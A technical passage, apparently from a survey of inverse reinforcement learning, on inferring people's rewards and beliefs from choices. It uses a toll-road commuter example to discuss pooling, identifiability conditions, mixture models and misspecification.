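Suppose a commuter took the toll road on 15 of 20 mornings, and her current values are $u = 4$ and $d = 0.3$. These values imply log-odds of 0.2, or a 55% chance of taking the toll road each morning. The computer proposes $d = 0.4$, which raises the chance to 65% and makes her record 3.4 times as probable. If beliefs in the population have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a belief of 0.4 is 0.61 times as common as one of 0.3. The product of the two ratios is about 2. The computer accepts any proposal whose product is at least 1, so it accepts this one. If the product were below 1, the computer would accept the proposal with a probability equal to the product.

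Proposing $u = 5.33$ and leaving $d$ at 0.3 would have improved the fit by the same amount. With $\mu_u = 4$ and $\sigma_u = 1$, that value of $u$ is 0.41 times as common as 4, so the product is 1.4, and the computer would have accepted this proposal too.

For step 4, suppose three commuters' current beliefs are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. The computer draws a new population mean from a range centred near 0.3 and a new standard deviation from a range around 0.2. Both ranges are wide because there are only three people. After thousands of cycles, the values the computer drew show which parameter values are plausible and how uncertain the estimates are.

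Step 2 is trivial for the toll road but takes most of the computing time in sequential problems. With 100 states and 4 actions, substituting the values into the equations once takes about 40,000 multiplications. Each substitution multiplies the remaining error by $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$, making the error a thousand times smaller takes 66 substitutions. That is 2.6 million multiplications for one proposal, and 2.6 trillion for 100 people over 10,000 cycles. An ordinary computer can manage this, but 10,000 states would require 10,000 times as many multiplications. Assuming that people fall into five types would cut the number of planning problems per cycle from 100 to five.

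### Partial pooling

Suppose for now that everyone has $u = 4$ and that the analyst knows it. Beliefs have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. One commuter takes the toll road on 73% of the mornings in her record, which on its own implies $d = 0.5$. The best estimate of her belief is approximately a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.3. The weight on her own choices is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + e^2}$$

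where $e$ is the standard error of the estimate based on her choices alone.

| Mornings observed | Standard error $e$ | Weight on her own choices | Estimate of $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 24% | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 76% | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 97% | 0.49 |

If she really believes the advantage is 0.5, pulling the estimate of her belief towards the population average makes it less accurate. But many people look unusual after ten mornings only by chance, so pulling everyone's estimate towards the average reduces the typical error across the group.

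When both $u$ and $d$ are unknown, the population distribution matters however long the record is, because her choices reveal only the product $du$, which is 2 here. Among the pairs that multiply to 2, the model favours those that are most common in the population. Taking the means as 4 and 0.3 again, the most probable pair depends on the two spreads:

| $\sigma_u$ | $\sigma_d$ | Most probable $u$ | Most probable $d$ |
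|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.09 | 0.489 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.90 | 0.408 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 6.55 | 0.305 |

The first row is close to the shared-preference answer, and the last is close to the shared-belief answer. The data determine the product of reward and belief, but how that product is divided between them depends on the population distribution.

Data from a large group may not be enough to learn the two spreads. Suppose the log-odds of thousands of commuters follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. This distribution would arise if everyone had $u = 4$ and their beliefs had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. It would also arise if everyone believed in an advantage of 0.3 and their values of punctuality had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.67. Because the two populations produce identical data, the analyst's choice between them depends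 on prior assumptions about $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_d$.

If the road authority convinced everyone that the advantage was 0.5, each commuter in the first population would take the toll road on 73% of mornings. In the second population, about a sixth of commuters would take it on fewer than 42% of mornings, and another sixth on more than 91%.

If both $u$ and $d$ varied across a population, the distribution of log-odds would be slightly lopsided, because the product of two independent normal variables isn't normal. With data from enough people, a researcher could detect this and estimate both spreads. But the estimates would depend on the assumption that preferences and beliefs are each normally distributed. If only beliefs varied and their distribution was lopsided, the data could look the same.

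### Estimating one person's rewards and beliefs together

Several methods built for one person could handle the individual level of a hierarchical model. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimate a person's reward and beliefs about the dynamics at the same time. They contrast this with the common two-stage approach, which first estimates the dynamics from recorded transitions and then infers the reward as if the person believed in those dynamics.

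Their prior distribution favours accurate beliefs. For every recorded transition, they ask how probable the person would have thought it, and give more weight to beliefs under which the transitions that happened were likely ones. The best estimate maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log \pi(a|s;\theta,\phi) + \eta \log T_\phi(s'|s,a)\big]$$

where $\eta$ says how strongly the analyst expects her to be right about the world. At $\eta = 0$ only her choices count, and as $\eta$ grows the estimated beliefs must match the recorded transitions ever more closely.

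To fit the choices, the algorithm compares the person's action with the action the current policy gives in the same situation, and simulates what follows each under the estimated dynamics. It then raises the reward along the paths that follow her actions and lowers it along the others. It also changes the estimated dynamics so that her actions lead to more valuable states. Both changes make her behaviour look more sensible, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that without some restriction nobody could tell a high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs. They say their prior reduces this problem "to some extent".

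The prior removes the ambiguity for the commuter who takes the toll road on 73% of mornings, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose she has $u = 4$ and $d = 0.5$, and the toll road's true advantage is 0.1. Every pair with $du = 2$ fits her choices equally well, so the prior alone determines the estimate of $d$, which is 0.1. The estimate of $u$ is then 20 for any positive $\eta$. The strength of the prior matters only if something else limits the reward, such as a second prior that makes 20 implausible. The same applies to sequential problems with an unrestricted reward, because Cao and colleagues' theorem guarantees that for any beliefs, including accurate ones, some reward fits the choices perfectly.

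The prior also doesn't restrict beliefs about actions that the data don't contain. Wei and colleagues show that when $\eta$ is large, their method fills these gaps with nearly worst-case outcomes, so the learned policy avoids situations it has no data on. This is useful for a robot, but it would be a mistake to treat the estimated dynamics as the person's actual beliefs and conclude that she fears everything she hasn't tried.

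Wei and colleagues aimed to learn robust policies, and they report that their algorithms outperformed leading methods in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used for robot control. They also prove a bound on how far the learner's performance can differ from the expert's. The bound multiplies errors in the policy by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and errors in the dynamics by a factor that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 and its square is 10,000, which helps explain why they prefer accurate dynamics.

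Earlier methods for estimating rewards and dynamics together solved the planning problem exactly, which Wei and colleagues say is feasible only when the states are few enough to list in a table. Their method updates the policy in small steps, at a faster rate than the reward and the dynamics, and never solves the planning problem completely. A hierarchical model for a large problem would probably need a similar shortcut.

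### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate a person's beliefs and rewards in separate steps. They first infer her internal dynamics by watching her perform tasks whose rewards they know, then use those dynamics to infer her goals in new tasks. In principle, their algorithm could also learn the dynamics when the rewards are unknown, but they found that this usually made the problem too difficult.

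Even with a known reward, many beliefs can explain the same behaviour. If there is only one task, the algorithm may infer that the person expects every action to take her straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks and assume that her beliefs are the same in all of them. This reverses the earlier case of people who share a reward but hold different beliefs, since one person's beliefs now stay fixed while the reward changes.

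They also try restricting what she can be wrong about. She knows what effects the actions can have but may mix up which action has which effect, like someone who presses "left" expecting the effect of "up". For each state and action, the unknowns are the probabilities that she had each available action in mind. With 100 states and 4 actions, this leaves 1,200 unknowns instead of 39,600. Each task supplies 300 choice probabilities, so matching the number of unknowns would take four tasks instead of 132.

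The restriction excludes some ordinary mistakes, though. If the toll road actually raises the chance of being on time by 0.1, a commuter who confuses the two roads can believe that its advantage is anywhere between $-0.1$ and 0.1. She can't believe that it is 0.5, because no mixture of the two real roads has that effect.

In a simulated grid world, Reddy and colleagues found that a standard IRL algorithm learned accurate rewards when they gave it the inferred beliefs, but not when it assumed that the simulated user knew the real dynamics. They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The inferred dynamics explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The researchers then used the inferred dynamics to work out where each player was trying to go, and chose the controls that would take the craft there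 under the real physics.

In a population study, each participant could do a few such tasks before the analyst observed her everyday choices. The analyst could then estimate each $\phi_i$ from the tasks and use the everyday choices to estimate the rewards. This assumes that participants want to achieve the goal they are given in the task. If a player enjoyed crashing the spacecraft, the analyst would wrongly infer that she had very strange beliefs about gravity. The method also assumes that each participant's beliefs stay the same, which Reddy and colleagues think is reasonable for people who have practised with a system but still find it unintuitive.

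### Treating differences as errors

Other methods give everyone the same reward function and let individuals deviate from the behaviour that would maximise it, for reasons that need not involve their beliefs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that everyone shares one reward function and one set of dynamics, and treats each deviation as an error of limited size. For each demonstrator $k$, the analyst sets $\epsilon_k$, the most reward she could be losing compared with the best possible behaviour. The feasible set contains every reward function under which no demonstrator $k$ loses more than $\epsilon_k$.

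Each new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues scale rewards to add up to one, and prove that the set shrinks if a new demonstrator spends enough time on combinations of state and action that nobody has visited before. If the others have covered 50 combinations, and she spends 20% of her (discounted) time outside them, a declared level below $0.2/50 = 0.004$ guarantees that the set shrinks. They also give conditions under which the remaining rewards are close to those that would make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that behaviour.

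The method can handle a false belief without representing it. Take the two neighbours, both with $u = 4$ and $c = 1$, and suppose the toll road's true advantage is 0.1, so that taking it leaves them 0.6 worse off. The first neighbour takes it on 73% of mornings and loses an average of 0.44 a morning, while the second takes it on 35% and loses 0.21. If the analyst declares exactly these average losses and knows $c$, every $u$ between 4 and 13.3 remains possible. This range is wide but includes the true value, whereas a model in which the first neighbour is well informed would put $u$ at 20.

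The levels are hard to know because the analyst must know how much the first neighbour loses by her own standards before learning what those standards are. If the analyst declares 0.2 for her instead of 0.44, only values of at least 7.3 remain, which excludes the true value of 4. Kim and colleagues assume that the declared levels never exclude the rewards they are looking for. An error bound also doesn't explain why someone errs, so it can't predict that the first neighbour will use the toll road less once she learns the truth.

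A related approach gives each person her own noise level, as a measure of skill. Kim and colleagues compare their method with one of these, and prove that the noise-based method can settle on a clearly wrong reward in cases where theirs comes arbitrarily close to the right ones. Different noise levels couldn't explain the neighbours' choices either. If two people share rewards and beliefs, more noise moves one of them closer to taking the toll road half the time, but it can't put them on opposite sides of 50%.

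### Finding hidden types

Parts of a population can be identified even when everything in it varies. One positive result concerns populations with a limited number of types, where the analyst doesn't know who belongs to which type, how large the types are, or how each type behaves.

Suppose half the commuters take the toll road with probability 0.73 every morning and the other half with probability 0.35. On one morning the analyst sees only that 54% of them take it. If everyone had a 54% chance each day, 29% would take the toll road on both of two given mornings, and 16% on all three of three. The real figures are 33% and 22%, because the first type keeps coming back. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two probabilities and $m$ the share of the first type. Then

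$$mp + (1-m)q = 0.54, \quad mp^2 + (1-m)q^2 = 0.328, \quad mp^3 + (1-m)q^3 = 0.216$$

The true values are the only solution to these three equations, apart from the order of the types. Two mornings would give only two equations for the three unknowns.

This simple method needs at least $2M - 1$ periods for $M$ types. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2006) shows that three periods can be enough for more than two types if people's circumstances vary. For example, with four different levels of the toll, three mornings could identify up to five types. The types must respond to the toll in sufficiently different ways and differ in how often they start with some combination of situation and choice. If they don't differ at the start, the analyst needs a fourth period.

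The three-period result assumes that the real transition probabilities are the same for all types. This assumption fits people who hold different beliefs but live in the same world, because their beliefs affect only their choice probabilities, which Kasahara and Shimotsu leave unrestricted. If the real transitions also differ, for instance because one type's health declines faster, their conditions require six periods. Six periods are also enough when people's choices depend directly on their previous choices, as when a commuter takes the toll road out of habit.

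This gives the analyst the size of each type and its choice probabilities, but not its rewards or beliefs. Kasahara and Shimotsu say their result reduces the identification problem to the one that exists when everyone is alike. The analyst would still need a method like An and colleagues' to separate beliefs from rewards within each type.

### When an experimenter can vary the payoffs

Decision theorists have found conditions under which choices do reveal how both beliefs and tastes vary in a population. In random subjective expected utility, each option is a list of prizes, one for each state of the world, like a bet that pays differently depending on the weather. A person has a belief $q(s)$ about each state and a utility $U$ for each prize. The probability of seeing option $f$ chosen from a menu $F$ is the share of people for whom it has the highest expected utility:

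$$\Pr(f|F) = \pi\Big\{(q,U) : \sum_s q(s)\,U(f(s)) \ge \sum_s q(s)\,U(g(s)) \text{ for every } g \in F\Big\}$$

Here $\pi$ is the joint distribution of beliefs and tastes, not a policy. Lu (2016), in *Supplement to "Random Choice and Private Information"*, gives six conditions on choices that hold if and only if some such distribution can explain the choices. Adding a seventh condition restricts the population to shared tastes, which corresponds to letting $\sigma_u$ go to zero. When each option on a menu gives the same outcome in every state, beliefs don't matter, so people with the same tastes must all choose the same option.

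Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, proves that the distribution is unique in a version of this model where the analyst sees choices from a rich variety of menus and which state occurs. Any two explanations of the data must then contain the same beliefs in the same proportions, with utilities that differ only in their units and zero point.

Varied payoffs can separate people's beliefs from their preferences, which toll-road choices can't do. For example, an employer offers staff a bet on whether the toll road will be faster tomorrow. Half of the staff think the chance that it will be faster is 0.8, and the other half think it is 0.2. Half value a day off twice as much as a cash bonus, and the other half value it half as much as the bonus.

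If people choose between a bet that pays a day off and a lottery ticket for the same day off, the value of the prize cancels. The employer can then learn the distribution of beliefs by varying the ticket's chance of winning and seeing how many people switch. A choice between lottery tickets for a day off and lottery tickets for the bonus reveals the distribution of tastes in the same way.

A third menu shows how beliefs and preferences are correlated, even if the employer never sees the same person choose twice. Suppose the bet pays a day off and the alternative is a 30% chance of the bonus. If the optimists are the ones who value days off highly, the bet is worth $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ bonuses to them and $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ to the pessimists, so half the staff take it. If the pessimists are the ones who value days off highly, the bet is worth 0.4 to everybody, and they all take it.

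This depends on people maximising expected utility. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows that for some other kinds of preference, the share of people choosing each option from each menu does not determine a unique distribution of preferences. The analyst may then need to know how the same people choose from several menus.

The model can also describe one person whose mood changes from day to day. Karni and Safra (2016), in *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty*, treat each state of mind as a set of beliefs and tastes, and look for the probabilities that a person assigns to her own future moods. Her choices among menus don't determine these probabilities uniquely, so Karni and Safra also use hypothetical preferences, such as whether she would rather hear Beethoven's Ninth Symphony in a good mood or Mozart's Requiem when depressed.

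Duraj applies the theory to discrimination in hiring. An employer who hires fewer applicants from one group may underestimate how well they will do the job, or may prefer not to employ them. Hiring rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations. With choices from sufficiently varied menus and a record of how the work turned out, the analyst can separate the two and check the employer's beliefs against the results.

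Few real datasets contain such menus. Employers choose whom to hire, but nobody offers them a full range of bets on how each applicant will perform. A draft of *Random Choice and Private Information*, the paper that Lu's supplement belongs to, leaves open what an analyst can infer from partial data. The theory also deals with beliefs about states that people can't influence, whereas internal dynamics are beliefs about what their own actions will do. To measure a commuter's beliefs about both roads with this method, an experimenter would have to settle bets about the road she didn't take, perhaps by sending another driver down it.

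An experimenter could run such bets with a sample of commuters and use the results to set the population distributions in a hierarchical model. If the results showed standard deviations of 0.2 for $u$ and 0.1 for $d$, around means of 4 and 0.3, this would be evidence for the first row of the earlier table. For a commuter outside the sample with $du = 2$, the best guess would then be $u = 4.09$ and $d = 0.489$. The experimenter still couldn't tell from her choices whether she fit this estimate or was one of the few people who hold ordinary beliefs and care unusually strongly about being on time.

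## How different people must be and how exactly their beliefs must be known

The rank condition shows whether two people's exact choice probabilities would determine their shared reward. With a limited number of recorded choices, an observer can only estimate those probabilities. Suppose the observer has 100 mornings of data on each of the two neighbours, who share $u = 4$ and $c = 1$. The first believes in an advantage of 0.5 and the second in an advantage of 0.1. For someone who takes the toll road with probability $p$, the log-odds estimated from $n$ mornings have a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. This is 0.23 for the first neighbour and 0.21 for the second, so the difference between their log-odds has a standard error of about 0.31. The observer estimates $u$ by dividing that difference by the gap in beliefs, 0.4, so the estimate of $u$ has a standard error of about 0.77.

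Now suppose the two women believe the advantage is 0.32 and 0.28, respectively. They still satisfy the rank condition, and perfect data would still give $u = 4$. But they take the toll road on 57% and 53% of mornings, and the observer has to divide a similar sampling error by 0.04 instead of 0.4, so the standard error of $u$ rises to about 7.1. The estimate would be negative more than a quarter of the time, leading the observer to conclude that the women want to be late. To match the precision of the first pair, the observer would need about 8,500 mornings from each woman, or more than 20 years of daily commuting.

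Observing more people can substitute for observing each person on more mornings. If 50 commuters believe the advantage is 0.32 and another 50 believe it is 0.28, with 100 mornings of data from each, the standard error falls to about 1.

Data from similar people can support good forecasts about others like them even when the observer doesn't know $u$ well, but they are poor evidence about anyone else. With only the two similar women, the estimated log-odds for someone who believes the advantage is 0.3 have a standard error of 0.14, so one standard error either side of the truth puts her use of the toll road between about 51% and 58%. For someone who believes the advantage is 0.5, the corresponding range is 39% to 92%.

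Widening the difference in beliefs eventually stops helping, because a person with extreme beliefs makes the same choice nearly every time. Over 100 mornings, a commuter who takes the toll road 95% of the time takes the free road only about five times, and the standard error of her estimated log-odds is 0.46, compared with 0.20 for someone who uses both roads equally. With $u = 4$ and $c = 1$, the best gap is about 1.2, which gives a standard error of 0.43.

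### Checking the rank condition with approximate beliefs

The observer may also have only approximate figures for people's beliefs. A tiny error in a matrix can change its rank, so two people who agree completely may appear to pass the test because of measurement error. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a version of the test that allows for error. It requires

$$\sigma > \epsilon \sqrt{2|\mathcal{A}|}\, \max(\gamma_1, \gamma_2)$$

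Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any of the estimated transition matrices, measured by how much the error can stretch a vector of length 1. The theorem describes $\sigma$ as the second smallest eigenvalue of the stacked matrix, but the proof uses the second smallest singular value, which exists even when a matrix isn't square.

A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. The smallest one here is zero, because adding a constant to the reward never affects choices. The second smallest, $\sigma$, measures the smallest effect that any other change of a given size in people's values could have on their choices. If $\sigma$ exceeds the threshold, the true matrices must satisfy the rank condition. With four actions and discount factors of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5 times $\epsilon$.

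In a simpler equivalent of the toll-road example, each measured belief could be wrong by up to 0.02. If the measured beliefs are 0.5 and 0.1, the true gap is between 0.36 and 0.44, and an observer with exact log-odds could place $u$ between 3.6 and 4.4. If they are 0.32 and 0.28, the true gap is between 0 and 0.08, so the observer can't be sure that the women disagree at all, and $u$ could be any number above 2.

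Rolland and colleagues also calculate how many observed transitions are enough to reach a given accuracy. Halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many. For 100 states and 4 actions, their formula guarantees an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence after about 4.5 million observations of each action. This is a worst-case figure, so fewer would probably be enough in practice. The formula is for estimating the real dynamics, so it applies to people's beliefs only if those people are well informed. The threshold for $\sigma$ applies to errors from any source, including a survey.

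Passing this test doesn't guarantee an accurate reward estimate. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, worth 1 and 0. One expert has no influence over which state comes next. The other's only influence is one action in the worthless state that makes staying there slightly more likely. The pair satisfies the rank condition however small that influence is. But since neither expert can affect the state much, both behave almost as they would if the reward were reversed, and an observer with limited data could easily infer the reversed reward.

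The mistake matters once an agent has real control. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a third environment where an agent in the good state can choose to stay or leave. Under the choice formula, an agent with the true reward would stay 66% of the time, and one with the reversed reward only 36%.

### The angle between two people's ambiguities

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different two people's dynamics are. Each person has a family of reward changes that leave her behaviour the same. In the toll-road example, this family is a line. The choices of the commuter who believes in an advantage of 0.5 fit every pair on $c = 0.5u - 1$, and her neighbour's choices fit every pair on $c = 0.1u + 0.6$. On a graph with equal scales, the lines cross at an angle of 21 degrees. For the women with beliefs of 0.32 and 0.28, the angle is only 2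 degrees.

With limited data, each line widens into a strip. Two strips that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small area, but two nearly parallel strips overlap in a long, thin one, and the true reward could be anywhere in it.

In larger problems, each family has one dimension per state, so it takes several angles, called principal angles, to describe how two families are oriented relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one family and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle that remains after setting aside the two directions that gave the first, and so on. Between two people's families, the first principal angle is always zero because both contain the harmless constant. The second, $\theta_2$, is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. If it is small but not zero, some reward change has no effect on one person's behaviour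 and hardly any on the other's.

Suppose each person's data place the reward within a distance $\delta$ of her own family of possible rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, apart from the constant, the error in the reward is then at most

$$\frac{\delta}{\sin(\theta_2/2)}$$

For the strips in the toll-road example, the same geometry multiplies $\delta$ by 5.5 at 21 degrees and by 55 at 2 degrees. This tenfold difference is close to the ninefold difference in the standard errors of $u$.

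Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound how much reward someone could lose by acting on the estimated reward in any other environment. The bound grows with the square of $1/\sin(\theta_2/2)$, so halving a small angle makes it about four times as large. For groups of more than two, the theorem uses only the most different pair, and they note that the result may be loose. The bound also includes constants that can be enormous, especially when people's choices are not very noisy. It is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of people than for predicting the size of an actual error.

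Under a second theorem, a reward learned from one person transfers approximately to another environment if the largest principal angle between the two environments is small. For beliefs, this means that data on one commuter can predict the behaviour of another who has almost the same beliefs, even if the inferred reward is wrong.

To test the theory, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour simulated pairs of experts on a windy six-by-six grid. The wind blew north for one expert and east for the other, and pushed them an extra step with a probability of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Stronger wind made the second principal angle larger. The researchers then used the inferred reward in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but the controls switched around. A larger angle brought the inferred reward closer to the truth and improved behaviour in both environments. When the angle was small,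 the result depended heavily on the algorithm's starting point.

Even the smallest dataset in this experiment had 100,000 choices from each expert, in 1,000 paths of 100 steps. Few studies of people collect nearly that many. The observer also needs to know the two people's beliefs accurately to calculate the angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on the error in $\sin\theta_2$ is $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|/|\mathcal{A}|}$ times the combined error in the two people's transition matrices. For a grid of this size with $\gamma = 0.9$, that factor is 27.

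### Choosing whom to observe

An observer who can choose whom to study may need much less data. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a learner has a list of possible environments and decides where to watch the expert next. The algorithm first tries each environment in turn, then picks the one whose demonstrations should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. An observer who had already measured many people's beliefs could choose participants in the same way.

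Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the largest loss in any listed environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The loss falls faster than in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, where making the experts' behaviour fit a hundred times more closely takes 10,000 times as many demonstrations. For environments not on the list, part of the error may never disappear, because the listed environments provide no information about some parts of the reward. Similarly, people who all hold the same beliefs about buses might never show how they feel about some features of bus travel.

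In one experiment, the learner had ten environments with 20 states and 5 actions each, and received 100 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues then measured the largest loss over 1,000 new environments.

| Method | Environments equally different | Some similar, some isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
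| One environment only | 0.182 | 0.244 |

Active choice helped most when the environments were unevenly different. When all of them revealed the same information, it made no difference.

In another experiment, with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The algorithm often picked unsolvable mazes. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that she doesn't prefer any of the cells she can reach. A person who wrongly believed that the goals were walled off would wander too, and an observer who knew about her belief could learn the same thing.

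### Random errors in measured beliefs

Suppose half of a large group of commuters believe that the toll road's advantage is 0.5 and half believe it is 0.1, so their beliefs have a variance of 0.04. An observer asks them what they expect, and their answers contain random errors with a variance of 0.02. The errors average to zero, but the observer's estimate of $u$ will still be too low. Someone who reports an unusually high belief has probably erred upwards, so she will use the toll road less than her answer suggests. When the observer regresses log-odds on reported beliefs, the line is too flat:

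$$\hat{u} = 4 \times \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.02} = 2.67$$

The estimate of $c$ falls too, from 1 to 0.6. More commuters or more mornings only make the observer more certain of the wrong answer.

The damage depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences in belief. If half the commuters believed the advantage was 0.32 and half believed it was 0.28, the same errors would reduce the estimate of $u$ to about 0.08, and the observer would conclude that people hardly care about being on time.

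One remedy is to ask everyone twice. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the correlation between the answers shows what share of the variation is real. Here it would be 2/3, and dividing 2.67 by 2/3 gives the correct value, 4. But if a commuter rounds her belief to 0.5 both times, her answers will look reliable even though both contain the same error.

The observer can also reverse the regression and predict reported beliefs from log-odds. Errors in the reported beliefs then don't bias the slope, which is $1/u$, but sampling errors in the log-odds flatten it and make the estimate of $u$ too high. With 100 mornings per person, the reversed regression estimates $u$ at about 4.3. If everyone shares the same preferences and noise level, the two regressions put $u$ between 2.67 and 4.3. Errors that vary with people's preferences are harder to handle.

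### Unequal noise levels

The equations also need each person's noise level. Suppose the neighbour who believes in an advantage of 0.1 has a noise level of 2, but the observer assumes it is 1, as it is for the other commuter. Her log-odds are $-0.3$ instead of $-0.6$, so the observer solves

$$0.5u - c = 1, \qquad 0.1u - c = -0.3$$

and gets $u = 3.25$ and $c = 0.625$ instead of 4 and 1. An observer who already knew the correct reward would misread her belief instead, as 0.175. One who knew her belief and her value of punctuality would conclude that she minds the toll less than the other woman does, with $c = 0.7$.

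Extra noise moves log-odds towards zero, so the direction of the error depends on people's initial log-odds. In the pair with beliefs of 0.32 and 0.28, doubling the second woman's noise lowers her log-odds from 0.12 to 0.06. This widens the gap between the two women's log-odds and raises the observer's estimate of $u$ to 5.5.

The problem is milder if noise levels vary across a large group but are unrelated to beliefs. The estimates of $u$ and $c$ change by the same factor, so the observer still learns how people weigh punctuality against the toll.

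An observer can detect the difference in noise when the toll changes. Suppose a higher toll raises $c$ from 1 to 2 for everyone. The log-odds of the commuter with a noise level of 1 fall by 1, while her noisier neighbour's fall by 0.5. If both women dislike the toll equally, the observer can infer that the neighbour is twice as noisy without knowing what either of them believes.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their results to experts who don't behave exactly as the model assumes. If each expert's behaviour can be off by $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$, measured in lost value, the guarantee for $K$ experts gets worse by an amount proportional to $2K\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$. More data can't remove this error, and a small angle between the experts magnifies it just as it magnifies sampling error. Villin and colleagues report that a wrong noise level adds an error proportional to how far the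 expert is from optimal under the assumed model.

### How much a wrong model of beliefs matters

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied the more general problem of an observer who assumes the wrong model of how people turn rewards into behaviour. They call the assumed model robust if the inferred reward is always within a chosen distance of the true one. They measure distance by whether the two rewards rank policies in the same order, because rewards with similar numbers can rank policies in opposite orders. They conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The model includes the transition probabilities, so a wrong assumption about what people believe is one such mistake.

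In the toll-road example, suppose a commuter has $u = 40$ and $c = 19$ and believes in an advantage of 0.5. Her log-odds are 1, the same as for a commuter with $u = 4$ and $c = 1$. An observer who thinks she believes in 0.4 will predict that she would still take the toll road on 73% of mornings if someone told her the advantage was 0.4, but she would take it on only 5%. For the commuter with $u = 4$, the correct figure is 65%, so the same mistake about beliefs causes a much smaller error. Unless the observer can put an upper limit on how much people might care, a small error in beliefs can lead to an arbitrarily large error in log-odds.

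Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They found assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of human behaviour, so a better model guarantees a smaller worst-case error. They checked their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which is rarely true in practice. Many of the results also require strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the fit gets worse at a guaranteed rate as the reward moves away from the best one. Hong and colleagues leave open whether this condition usually holds.

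These objections are weaker when an observer pools data from people whose known beliefs differ widely, because those data can determine a single best-fitting reward. For the pair with a belief gap of 0.4, an error of 0.1 in one woman's predicted log-odds changes $u$ by 0.25. With a gap of 0.04, the same error changes $u$ by 2.5. The error in $u$ is proportional to the error in log-odds in both cases, but for the pair with similar beliefs, even a small error in log-odds can make the estimate useless.

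A rough model of people's mistakes may be much better than none. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared several ways of inferring rewards from simulated people with known biases, using random decision problems and a driving task. Wrongly assuming that people made only random mistakes made the inference far worse. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often much better, as was assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness for a short-sighted person.

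The same can be true of beliefs. In the earlier example, an observer who wrongly assumed that the commuter was well informed estimated $u$ at 20 instead of 4. An observer who realises that she exaggerates the advantage, but guesses that she believes it is 0.3 when she actually believes it is 0.5, will estimate $u$ at 6.7.

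## What goes wrong when preferences and beliefs are correlated

Suppose that the commuters who expect the most of the toll road are also the ones who mind the toll least. They all place the same value on punctuality, $u = 4$, but commuter $i$'s dislike of the toll now varies with her belief:

$$c_i = c + \rho\,(d_i - \bar d)$$

Here $\bar d$ is the group's mean belief, $c$ is the average dislike of the toll, and $\rho$ is how much the dislike changes with each unit of belief. Her log-odds are then

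$$\ell_i = d_i u - c_i = d_i\,(u - \rho) - (c - \rho \bar d)$$

This is still a straight line in $d_i$. An observer who assumes shared preferences and regresses log-odds on beliefs gets a slope of $u - \rho$ and mistakes it for $u$.

With $c = 1$, $\bar d = 0.3$ and $\rho = -2$, the regression returns $u = 6$ and $c = 1.6$. A commuter who believes the advantage is 0.5 has $c_i = 0.6$ and log-odds of 1.4, and one who believes it is 0.1 has $c_i = 1.4$ and log-odds of $-1$. The wrong estimates fit both commuters exactly, because $6 \times 0.5 - 1.6 = 1.4$ and $6 \times 0.1 - 1.6 = -1$. They also fit every other commuter whose dislike of the toll follows the same rule, so checking a third one would not expose the error.

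The mistake shows up when beliefs change. Suppose everyone learns that the toll road's true advantage is 0.6. The pooled model predicts log-odds of 2.0 for everyone, but the actual log-odds are 1.8 for the woman who had believed the advantage was 0.5 and 1.0 for the woman who had believed it was 0.1.

| Original belief | Use of the toll road before the news | Pooled forecast | Actual use after the news |
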